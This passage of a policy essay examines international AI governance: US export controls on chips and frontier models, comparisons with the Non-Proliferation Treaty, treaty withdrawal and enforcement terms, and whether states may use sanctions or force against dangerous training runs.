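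In June the US government had restricted access to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreigners, including those living in America, according to a company statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Broadband Breakfast as *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

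Anthropic understood that officials were worried that users of Fable 5 could bypass a safeguard and search for software vulnerabilities, but the government gave it no specific details, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Days earlier, the company had called for stronger government powers to block dangerous models, and it complained that the US order did not follow principles of fair, fact-based regulation. A Canadian business that had started using Fable 5 that week would have had even more reason to complain, since its own government had no part in the decision.

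### A club and its members

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the chip rule in a press release dated 15 November, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same day, the State Department announced a declaration by Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on technology supply chains. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it with the United States (VOA, 2026). They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry relies on, and coordinate against "economic coercion".

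China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and divisions along ideological lines. But China has used its position in the supply chain in a similar way. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington.

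Signing the declaration did not guarantee favourable treatment. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but both now need American licences for advanced chips. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight point out that chip designers based there cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that would let factories ship their chips more easily.

### Controls by treaty and controls by one state

Malaysia could read the example treaty's rules before accepting them, and American and Malaysian developers would need the same licence. Under the November rule, Malaysia can negotiate with Washington or submit a comment within 60 days, as anyone can.

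Malaysia has chosen to negotiate. On 1 December its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies go only to the United States. He refused any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

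Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia needed the list to enforce US rules on its own soil.

Singapore already allows something close to foreign inspection. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could facilitate checks by American officials. One Singapore data-centre company had undergone a post-delivery check in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Foreign officials therefore do not need a world regulator to examine how a data centre uses its chips, but under this arrangement only Singapore's data centres are open to inspection.

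A single state can impose export controls faster than a treaty body can, and it can reverse them just as quickly. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, also sorted countries into three classes for chip exports. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes nearly unrestricted access for a group of countries close to the United States, none for China, Russia and other embargoed states, and national caps for dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland. The Trump administration formally rescinded the unenforced rule in the November text. Poland thus went from a national cap to no cap in less than two years through no decision of its own. A treaty would have taken longer to create, but one election in another country could not have overturned it as easily.

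### Whether the American position is consistent

Kratsios advised other governments to regulate AI on behalf of their own peoples. Malaysia's parliament will struggle to do that if a US government office decides which customers the country's most advanced data centres may serve.

The simplest American reply is that a country may decide what to do with its own goods. International law largely supports this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua and a deep cut in sugar imports did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, although the embargo breached a friendship treaty between the two countries. On that reasoning, customary law gives no country a right to another's goods, so Malaysia has no such right to American chips.

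This reply justifies refusing to sell, and probably conditions that a buyer accepts at the time of sale. It is a much weaker justification for conditions imposed later. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips in 2024 and rented most of them to a Chinese firm, relying on the bureau's advice that computing services were outside its rules. The company now needs a licence to continue, and the bureau maintains that chips supplied for such an arrangement were always covered. The bureau also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with consequences that include import restrictions. That threat pressures foreign governments to enforce American policy, which goes beyond deciding what to do with American goods.

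The security defence is stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that rented computing power could produce models that help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. A government has a duty to protect its people from such threats, and withholding chips is much milder than using force. The trade figures gave officials some reason for suspicion. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 per cent of the chips, although Wong says that most of those chips go directly to other countries.

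But this defence depends on the claim that AI development abroad can endanger Americans seriously enough to justify restricting it without the other country's consent. Australians could make the same claim about development in California, since an OpenAI model got into their Medicare portal. American officials could answer that they fear deliberate hostile use, while the Australian breach was an accident. They could also say that withholding a chip, unlike ordering a developer to suspend a training run, requires no authority over anybody.

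The American position does not strictly contradict itself, because a government can reject a world regulator and still control its exports. But it then has to accept similar treatment from other governments. If the Dutch government withheld lithography machines until American developers admitted foreign inspectors, American officials could not consistently call this an attack on American sovereignty while defending their own controls as self-government.

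### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have agreed to very unequal rules before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections.

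In return, the members without nuclear weapons received two promises. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race, but sets no deadline.

Stauffacher notes that many countries in the Global South think the richer members never properly kept the first promise. The suppliers were cautious because in 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate restrictions on nuclear trade, and developing countries inside the treaty complained that these restrictions denied them what Article IV had promised. In 2008 the group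 made an exception that allowed civil nuclear trade with India, which still had not joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get such trade could fairly question what they had gained by doing so.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian ones expired in February 2026. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against nine nuclear-armed states to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and in 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether any state had broken the duty.

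Still, the unequal treaty has probably made its weaker members safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Only nine have them today. A country without weapons gains a great deal if its neighbours have none either, even if the five keep theirs. An unfair treaty can therefore be worth joining, but that benefit does not excuse the stronger members from keeping their promises.

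An AI treaty would divide states into two classes, as the NPT does, if it allowed companies that had already trained systems above 10^26 FLOP to continue and prohibited everyone else from starting. The example agency avoids this by requiring every developer in a member state to hold a licence. The same inequality could still arise among its members if the agency approved only developers with a long safety record at that scale.

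### When unequal rules can be fair

The UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality does not require every rule to affect every country equally. States have consented, for example, to permanent seats on the Security Council and to weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund. It is harder to determine when an unequal arrangement is fair as well as legal.

Unequal effects are easiest to justify if they come from a rule that treats the same capability the same way. Stauffacher wants safety rules to follow "what systems can do, not who built them". His model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left most other banking rules to each country. More of those banks are in New York than in Nairobi, but an equally important Kenyan bank would face the same standards.

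The November rule fails this test. If two identical data centres in Malaysia are training models, one for an American company and the other for a Chinese company, only the Chinese company's project needs a licence under the data-centre control, even if the American model is more dangerous. A company's nationality can be relevant to military security because it may be good evidence that a rival's armed forces will benefit from the company's work. But it is almost useless for predicting whether a model will escape its developer's control.

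Compensation can help if a rule costs some countries much more than others. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in its worst case the American restrictions could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In an economy of roughly $470 billion, that would be about $900 million. Treaty members could afford to pay that if Malaysia's restraint made them safer. But a payment would give Malaysia no control over the next decision, and for Pettit a country that depends on another's goodwill is dominated even if it is well paid.

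A country therefore also needs a say in the rules, which many still lack. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belonged to none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries belonged to all of them. Exclusion explains only part of this absence. Some of the initiatives came from clubs such as the G7, which most countries cannot join, but others were open to governments that never signed up.

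The number of countries absent from major AI governance initiatives depends heavily on which initiatives are counted. It would fall to almost zero if the count included the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which every UN member can now attend. But taking part in a discussion does not give a country a vote on the rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), which covers developments up to mid-2025, finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important forms of cooperation. A better measure of influence would count the countries that have changed the text of a rule that binds them.

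A time limit can protect weaker states that have to accept unequal treaty terms at first. The NPT originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a chance to make renewal conditional on disarmament. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished that treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Members of an AI treaty who accept unequal terms should keep the power to let those terms lapse, because they may have little else to bargain with.

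### Access as the price of restraint

Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He therefore proposes negotiating safety duties and access to AI as a single bargain. Members could share several kinds of access, but the most reliable kinds are often the riskiest.

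| What members share | Whether they can take it back | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | The recipient depends on the provider |
| Time on large computing clusters | Yes, but not the models already trained there | Recipients could combine their shares for a frontier run |
| Model weights | No | Users can remove the safeguards |
| Money, medicines and other products | Not after delivery | The recipient gains no AI capability of its own |

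The Anthropic order shows the weakness of the first option, because foreign users lost two models as soon as one government objected. A treaty could require notice and reasons before such a cutoff. But a provider would still need to stop a criminal or a hostile army from using the model, and would probably insist on an exception for national security. That exception would leave a government that relied on the provider almost as dependent as before.

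Sharing computing time would give countries more independence, and small amounts would not spread frontier capabilities. Suppose the treaty required each licensed developer to contribute computing equal to 2 per cent of its training run. For the smallest licensed run, which costs about $140 million, the contribution would be worth $2.8 million and provide 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is far too little to train a new frontier model but could be very useful for adapting an existing one to a national language or health service. Stauffacher thinks such adaptation provides most of the development value at a fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. However, 50 such contributions to one regional centre would be enough for another run at the licensing threshold. The agency would have to license that run like any other, and refusing merely because the centre was a newcomer would break the promise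 of equal treatment.

Open weights offer the most secure access, since no government can recall them. Stauffacher wants development banks to fund open models as public goods, and his example is Apertus, a Swiss model released with its weights, data and training methods. That is sensible for models well below the frontier. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing its weights would give that ability to everyone, including people in countries that had never joined the treaty. It would be hard to justify releasing such a model as compensation while inspecting data centres to prevent the same danger.

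Separating peaceful from dangerous uses, already a problem with Article IV of the NPT, is harder for AI. Inspectors can often check whether a country is diverting fuel from a reactor, but the same general-purpose model might design both a vaccine and a pathogen. Under the treaty, countries could share the products of the most dangerous systems without sharing the systems. Poorer countries would get the medicines but still depend on others for the technology, and some would reasonably see this as repeating the NPT's division of states into two classes.

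A promise of access measured in chips could look generous but achieve very little, because donated chips are useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers. Stauffacher points out that about a third of humanity is still offline.

Control over chips makes the bargain harder to keep. Several countries that joined the NPT, including Sweden, had seriously considered building nuclear weapons, so they had restraint to offer. Most countries cannot train a frontier model now, and the governments that control the chip supply can keep them from doing so without offering anything in return. These countries still have a fair claim to a share of the benefits, but they have few ways to insist on it once they have joined. They would be in a stronger position if their duties began only after the promised computing power was running.

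## Refusal, withdrawal and enforcement

A government that rejects the example agency can stay out of the treaty, leave it later, or remain a member and ignore an order. How the members may respond depends on what that government agreed to and on how dangerous its developers' work is.

### States that never join

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty binds only its parties. If India did not join, an Indian company could therefore train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP without a licence. Members could still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, known as retorsion. They could end a research partnership or refuse to sell chips, provided no other agreement with India required them to continue.

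India would also remain bound by customary law, including the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. A treaty rule can become custom if states generally come to follow it because they consider it legally binding. But a state that consistently objects while the custom is forming is usually exempt, and the United States has been objecting to international AI rules all year.

The UN Charter contains the main exception. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and under Chapter VII the Council can order measures once it finds a threat to peace. For decades it aimed such orders at particular conflicts, as when it put an embargo on Iraq for invading Kuwait. In Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, without naming a country or setting an end date.

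The Council then treated weapons of mass destruction in the same way. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* found that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. It obliged all states to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain such weapons, and to guard the materials for making them. President George W. Bush had asked for a resolution in September 2003. According to Ahlström's account for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the aim was to close gaps in the law quickly and avoid slow negotiations over amending treaties. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the five permanent members discussed an American draft for months before they showed it to the ten elected members.

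Critics complained that the Council was making law for the world. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes the Council's president that April, who described the consultations as a major step towards having it "legislate for the rest of the United Nations' membership". *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst) also calls the resolution "legislative" and points out that states usually settle such matters by agreement. The Council's defenders can correctly answer that every UN member accepted Article 25 when it joined, but that is a weak form of consent. States gave the Council power to deal with emergencies, and 176 of the 191 members at the time had no vote on a permanent rule that bound them all.

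A similar resolution on AI could require every state to forbid unlicensed private training runs above 10^26 FLOP. In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council defined a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If the Council copied that wording, the new resolution would cover a company that hid a training run from its government, but probably not one whose government had approved a reckless run.

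The veto makes this route very unequal. It shields American and Chinese developers from any such order, while the five permanent members and any four others could impose limits on Brazil and Malaysia. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders measures under Chapter VII. Once adopted, a resolution with no end date could be repealed only by a new resolution, which any of the five could veto. A Council rule on AI would be much easier to defend if it expired after a few years and applied the same threshold to the permanent members' companies.

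### Leaving a treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nobody else has to agree that the events were extraordinary, but the member must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of it remained. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Many states do not accept that its withdrawal was valid, and the NPT's members have never jointly settled the question. The Security Council was still able to impose sanctions, in Resolution 1718, because its Chapter VII powers do not depend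 on a state's membership of the NPT. Likewise, if a state left an AI treaty, the treaty's agency would lose its authority over that state, but the Council could still impose sanctions.

Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that proposals for such agreements have concentrated on the restrictions and neglected how they should end. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, while some outsiders keep a modest ability to build frontier systems. The members cannot switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke compares eight treaty regimes to see how states have handled exit before. The table gives their withdrawal terms.

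| Treaty | Notice a state must give | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal, which many states dispute |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of violations |
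| Ozone convention and protocol (1985 and 1987) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | Six months | It expired, and Russia later suspended its part in a successor |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months, longer for a state at war | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

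None of these treaties sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly cover a single state that wants to leave early. Finke thinks an AI agreement needs rules for both cases, and judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four standards. A condition should accurately track whether AI has become safe enough, be verifiable by members, leave them enough sovereignty and, ideally, have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, partly because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

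The standards often conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but that isn't evidence of safety, and developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend those years preparing to rush ahead. A panel of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments could resent being bound by its decisions if it weighed unemployment or rogue AI differently than they did. If the cap were relaxed after a period without accidents, people who wanted to keep it would be tempted to cause one.

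Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member could respond before an outsider with newly acquired chips overtook it. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the exit clause. The Vienna Convention would then generally rule out withdrawal without the other parties' consent, unless the parties had meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw.

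### Why a fast exit is dangerous

Four months' notice may suit the state that is leaving, but the other members also need time to respond. A member with enough chips could start a 100-day training run on the day its notice expired and have the finished model just over seven months after announcing its departure. In that time the remaining members would have to find out what it was planning, negotiate with it and decide whether to restart their own programmes. Several of them could also leave the treaty for fear of falling behind.

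A quick exit does less harm when a state can undo the results. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement within months of leaving it the first time, and could then have made deeper emissions cuts to make up for the gap. Even nuclear weapons are partly reversible. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and international inspectors could check its account by tracing the uranium. A trained model is harder to undo because it is a file that can be copied. A government might regret training it, return to the treaty and delete it, but no inspector could prove that nobody had kept a copy. If the model had already escaped its developer's control, the government might not be able to delete it at all.

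A delay usually costs a modest and known amount. Suppose a model would be worth $1 trillion and each year of waiting reduces that value by 5 per cent. Extending the notice period from four months to twelve would then cost about $33 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the extra eight months are worthwhile for the world as long as they lower the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 3,000, through better tests or successful talks.

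*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require states to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Before leaving, a state would also have to hand over or disable every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, along with its machinery for making advanced chips. It would then be legally free to develop advanced AI but lack the hardware to do so. This requirement would also hurt hospitals and businesses that only run existing models, and it is hard to reconcile with a people's claim to be able to revoke what it has authorised.

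A milder rule could keep inspectors in place and the licensing duty in force for the full year of notice, and require the departing state to return only chips it had received as a benefit of membership. In 2009 the Security Council similarly urged nuclear suppliers to reserve a right to take back equipment from a state that left the NPT. But a year may be too long to wait if an outsider really is about to gain a decisive lead, and governments will probably ignore a notice period that they think endangers their survival. The treaty could allow a shorter one when an independent panel confirms the threat.

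### Breaking an accepted rule

In the hard case, the government of a country that is still a member refuses to carry out the agency's suspension of a training run because the legislature wants the run to continue. The other members have their strongest grounds for responding in this case, since they are asking the country to do what it promised.

If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the Vienna Convention allows the others, by unanimous agreement, to suspend or end the treaty with that party. But ending the treaty would free the country from the suspension order, which is what it wants. Countermeasures are more useful. They let an injured state temporarily withhold something it owes the offender, such as a trade concession. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require the injured state to demand compliance first, keep its response proportionate and not use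 force. It should also choose measures it can reverse. Members of the agency could fairly suspend the country's vote, refuse licences to its other developers and stop its share of any joint computing until it obeyed.

If a training run takes 100 days and trouble starts in the sixth week, enforcers would have only about 60 days to act before the run ends. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council can then demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

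The draft's first council members are the United States and China, and a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites and would have to rely on its intelligence services to watch the other. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no member used that procedure in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because openly accusing another government is diplomatically risky. The example agency should be able to send inspectors without waiting for a member to make an accusation.

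### Treaties that provide for force

Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, have moved from researchers to legislatures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a British bill introduced that month would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. In June, Miotti had suggested in Persuasion that members of such an agreement could deter outsiders through export controls,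 sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services.

The MIRI draft goes much further. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the example agency's threshold, and requires approval for those above 10^22. It also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Abecassis, one of its drafters, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition. Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and attacking hardware with military force.

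Scher and colleagues set conditions on attacks. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly explain its aims and what would end the operation, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The executive council reviews each attack afterwards, even if the attacker is the United States or China, which both sit on the council.

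The draft's legal basis is doubtful. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack. Under the classic test, set out by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster in the 1840s, the need must be instant and overwhelming and leave no moment for deliberation. A training run that might produce a dangerous model months later is not an armed attack and hardly meets that test. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

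The draft also cannot remove a non-party's protection under the Charter, because its members cannot give up another state's rights. They could promise not to retaliate against each other's attacks, as proposed in the draft, but India, as a non-party, would have made no such promise. Only the Security Council could clearly authorise force against India, and only if no permanent member vetoed it.

### From lost trade to air strikes

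Before putting pressure on a state, members should consider whether the measure is likely to reduce the danger and whether a milder one would be enough. They should also weigh the harm to the state's people, the quality of the evidence, and how the state might retaliate.

Refusing to sell advanced chips is the easiest enforcement measure to justify. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) notes that states could use it against both violators of an agreement and countries that stay outside it. It reduces a country's ability to carry out the dangerous activity, injures few people directly and can end as soon as the dispute does. Members need not treat it as a last resort, and a country's refusal to admit inspectors to a very large data centre would be enough evidence to justify it. Any retaliation would probably be through trade restrictions. The greater drawback is that a country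 cut off from foreign chips has good reason to make its own, and members would lose their influence once it did.

Sanctions on a developer's bank accounts or its directors' travel are heavier, but still fall mainly on people who take part in the decision. Such sanctions need better evidence, preferably from somebody other than a commercial rival. A general trade embargo is far harder to justify. The embargo on Iraq caused great hardship in the 1990s, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an invasion removed him. Sanctions also fail often. A study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 40 successes among 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, but the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only five. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not make North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons. Few embargoes could change a government's mind within 100 days, so an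 embargo might work as a threat before a training run but would be nearly useless once the run had begun.

Cyber sabotage can work faster and may kill nobody. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet worm to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. But an attack on a training run could create a new danger if it damaged the safety tests or monitoring without the developer noticing. The targeted country might also treat the attack as an act of war, or blame the wrong country.

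Bombing a data centre destroys chips that take a long time to replace. But the strike has to come before the developer finishes the model and copies it elsewhere, when the evidence about the model is weakest. Satellites can show a large building and its electricity supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new system or answering customers' questions. The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that governments can be confident and wrong about weapons even after years of inspections.

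Bombing can also make a state more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the 1981 attack led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026 grew into a regional confrontation over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reported in September that the lawmakers objected that nuclear sites under international safeguards had been attacked and that supervision had become a way to identify targets. By November the government had not decided to leave, but it said the strikes had disrupted normal cooperation with inspectors (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). If AI inspectors' reports were used to choose targets, governments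 would have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

### Whether a people may be forced

A government's recklessness does not make its people legitimate targets. The technicians and cleaners in a data centre did not decide to train the model, and many citizens may be trying to stop it. Even the voters in the hard case, who share responsibility for the decision, owe at most compensation for harm and a change of policy. Their responsibility does not entitle outsiders to kill them. An attack would also end the debate through which the people might have corrected the mistake.

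Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* allows a state to strike first only when an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. A country with a reckless AI developer may meet the last condition, but it does not meet the first, because nobody there intends to hurt anyone. On this view the country is careless rather than aggressive, so other states should respond with pressure and protest.

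The opposing case is that other states may act to protect the potential victims. If a man drives at high speed through a crowded street, bystanders may puncture his tyres to protect themselves or strangers, even if he means no harm. Similarly, self-determination does not shield a government that exposes Kenyans to a serious chance of death, because that decision was never its people's alone to make. Kenya cannot stop the training run itself, so a rule that also forbade stronger states to act would leave Kenyans with no protection.

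This argument seems right in principle, since few people would let a billion die rather than disable an empty building, but applying it depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and bombing it would only halve that chance, because the state might rebuild. On average the attack saves 40 million lives. If it has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, it also kills 20 million on average. With these figures, the attack does more harm than good if the original danger is below 0.5 per cent. The two groups of experts in the earlier example, who put the danger at 0.1 and 5 per cent, would therefore disagree about whether to bomb the building even if they agreed on everything else.

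Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and anyone who believes the danger is that high will find force much easier to defend. But a government cannot justify killing foreigners by its own estimate alone, particularly if it would also gain by crippling a competitor. It would need evidence about the particular training run, examined by independent experts, and a realistic prospect of stopping the run without a wider war. The last requirement practically rules out attacks on the United States or China, where most frontier training takes place. Force could be used mainly against weaker countries, so a treaty that relied on it would do little about the largest dangers while exposing small states to attack.

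## Institutional designs that could meet the objection

Other countries could do little by force to stop training runs in the United States or China, so a treaty that covers the largest dangers needs both governments to join willingly. They give up less authority by joining if the treaty covers few decisions and leaves most judgments to national officials, and they can accept more oversight from a body they partly control. Any of these concessions may also make the treaty less effective at preventing a disaster.

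### A narrow binding core

Stauffacher's proposal for the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and peace, would bind states by treaty only on two risks, loss of human control over the most advanced systems and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports. They would decide everything else for themselves, including industrial policy and rules on online content.

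A narrow core mainly weakens the second premise of the sovereignty objection, because it covers only systems that could cause a disaster abroad.

The duties would apply to a system if its training took more than a set amount of compute, somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and it had shown capabilities well beyond earlier systems. Requiring both is awkward because nobody would need a licence until tests revealed a dangerous capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) observes that governments often learn what a system can do only after developers have trained or even released it. Applying the conditions in sequence would be safer. A run above the compute threshold would need a licence and regular tests, and the agency could suspend it if a test gave a dangerous result.

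The bank rules that Stauffacher takes as his model also combine measurement with judgment. Regulators score banks on size, complexity, links to other banks and how easily competitors could replace them, then adjust the result. About 30 banks worldwide must hold extra capital and plan for their own failure. But the Basel Committee, which wrote these standards, says its decisions have no legal force, and national regulators apply them largely because other regulators expect them to. When Credit Suisse, one of these banks, collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set aside the plan for winding it up and arranged a takeover by UBS. The bank rules are therefore a good precedent for narrow scope, but a poor one for an agency whose orders a government must obey even when its own regulator advises against it.

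A narrow core also leaves gaps that developers could use. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that systems built on top of existing large models can have very different capabilities. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with the same amount. Training the resulting model has taken 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total, although neither run crossed the threshold. The treaty would have to count all the compute that went into a model, whoever paid for it.

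### How a threshold ages and who may change it

Over time, a compute threshold can become too high or too low. Better training methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and developers could build it without a licence if the threshold were still 10^26. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, because it brings ordinary businesses above 10^26. Even sympathetic researchers have differed by a factor of a hundred. Trager and colleagues suggested licences from about 10^24 FLOP, whereas Belfield took 10^26 as the emerging standard and expected it to rise, so that it would continue to affect only a few systems.

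Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold on a fixed schedule. The experts would probably notice before diplomats that the threshold no longer matched the danger. But the right threshold also depends on how much risk to accept, and the panel's forty scientists have no mandate to decide that for a country. Their review should therefore be advice to governments.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It offers a way to settle some questions by binding vote and leave others to each state's consent. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, and the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

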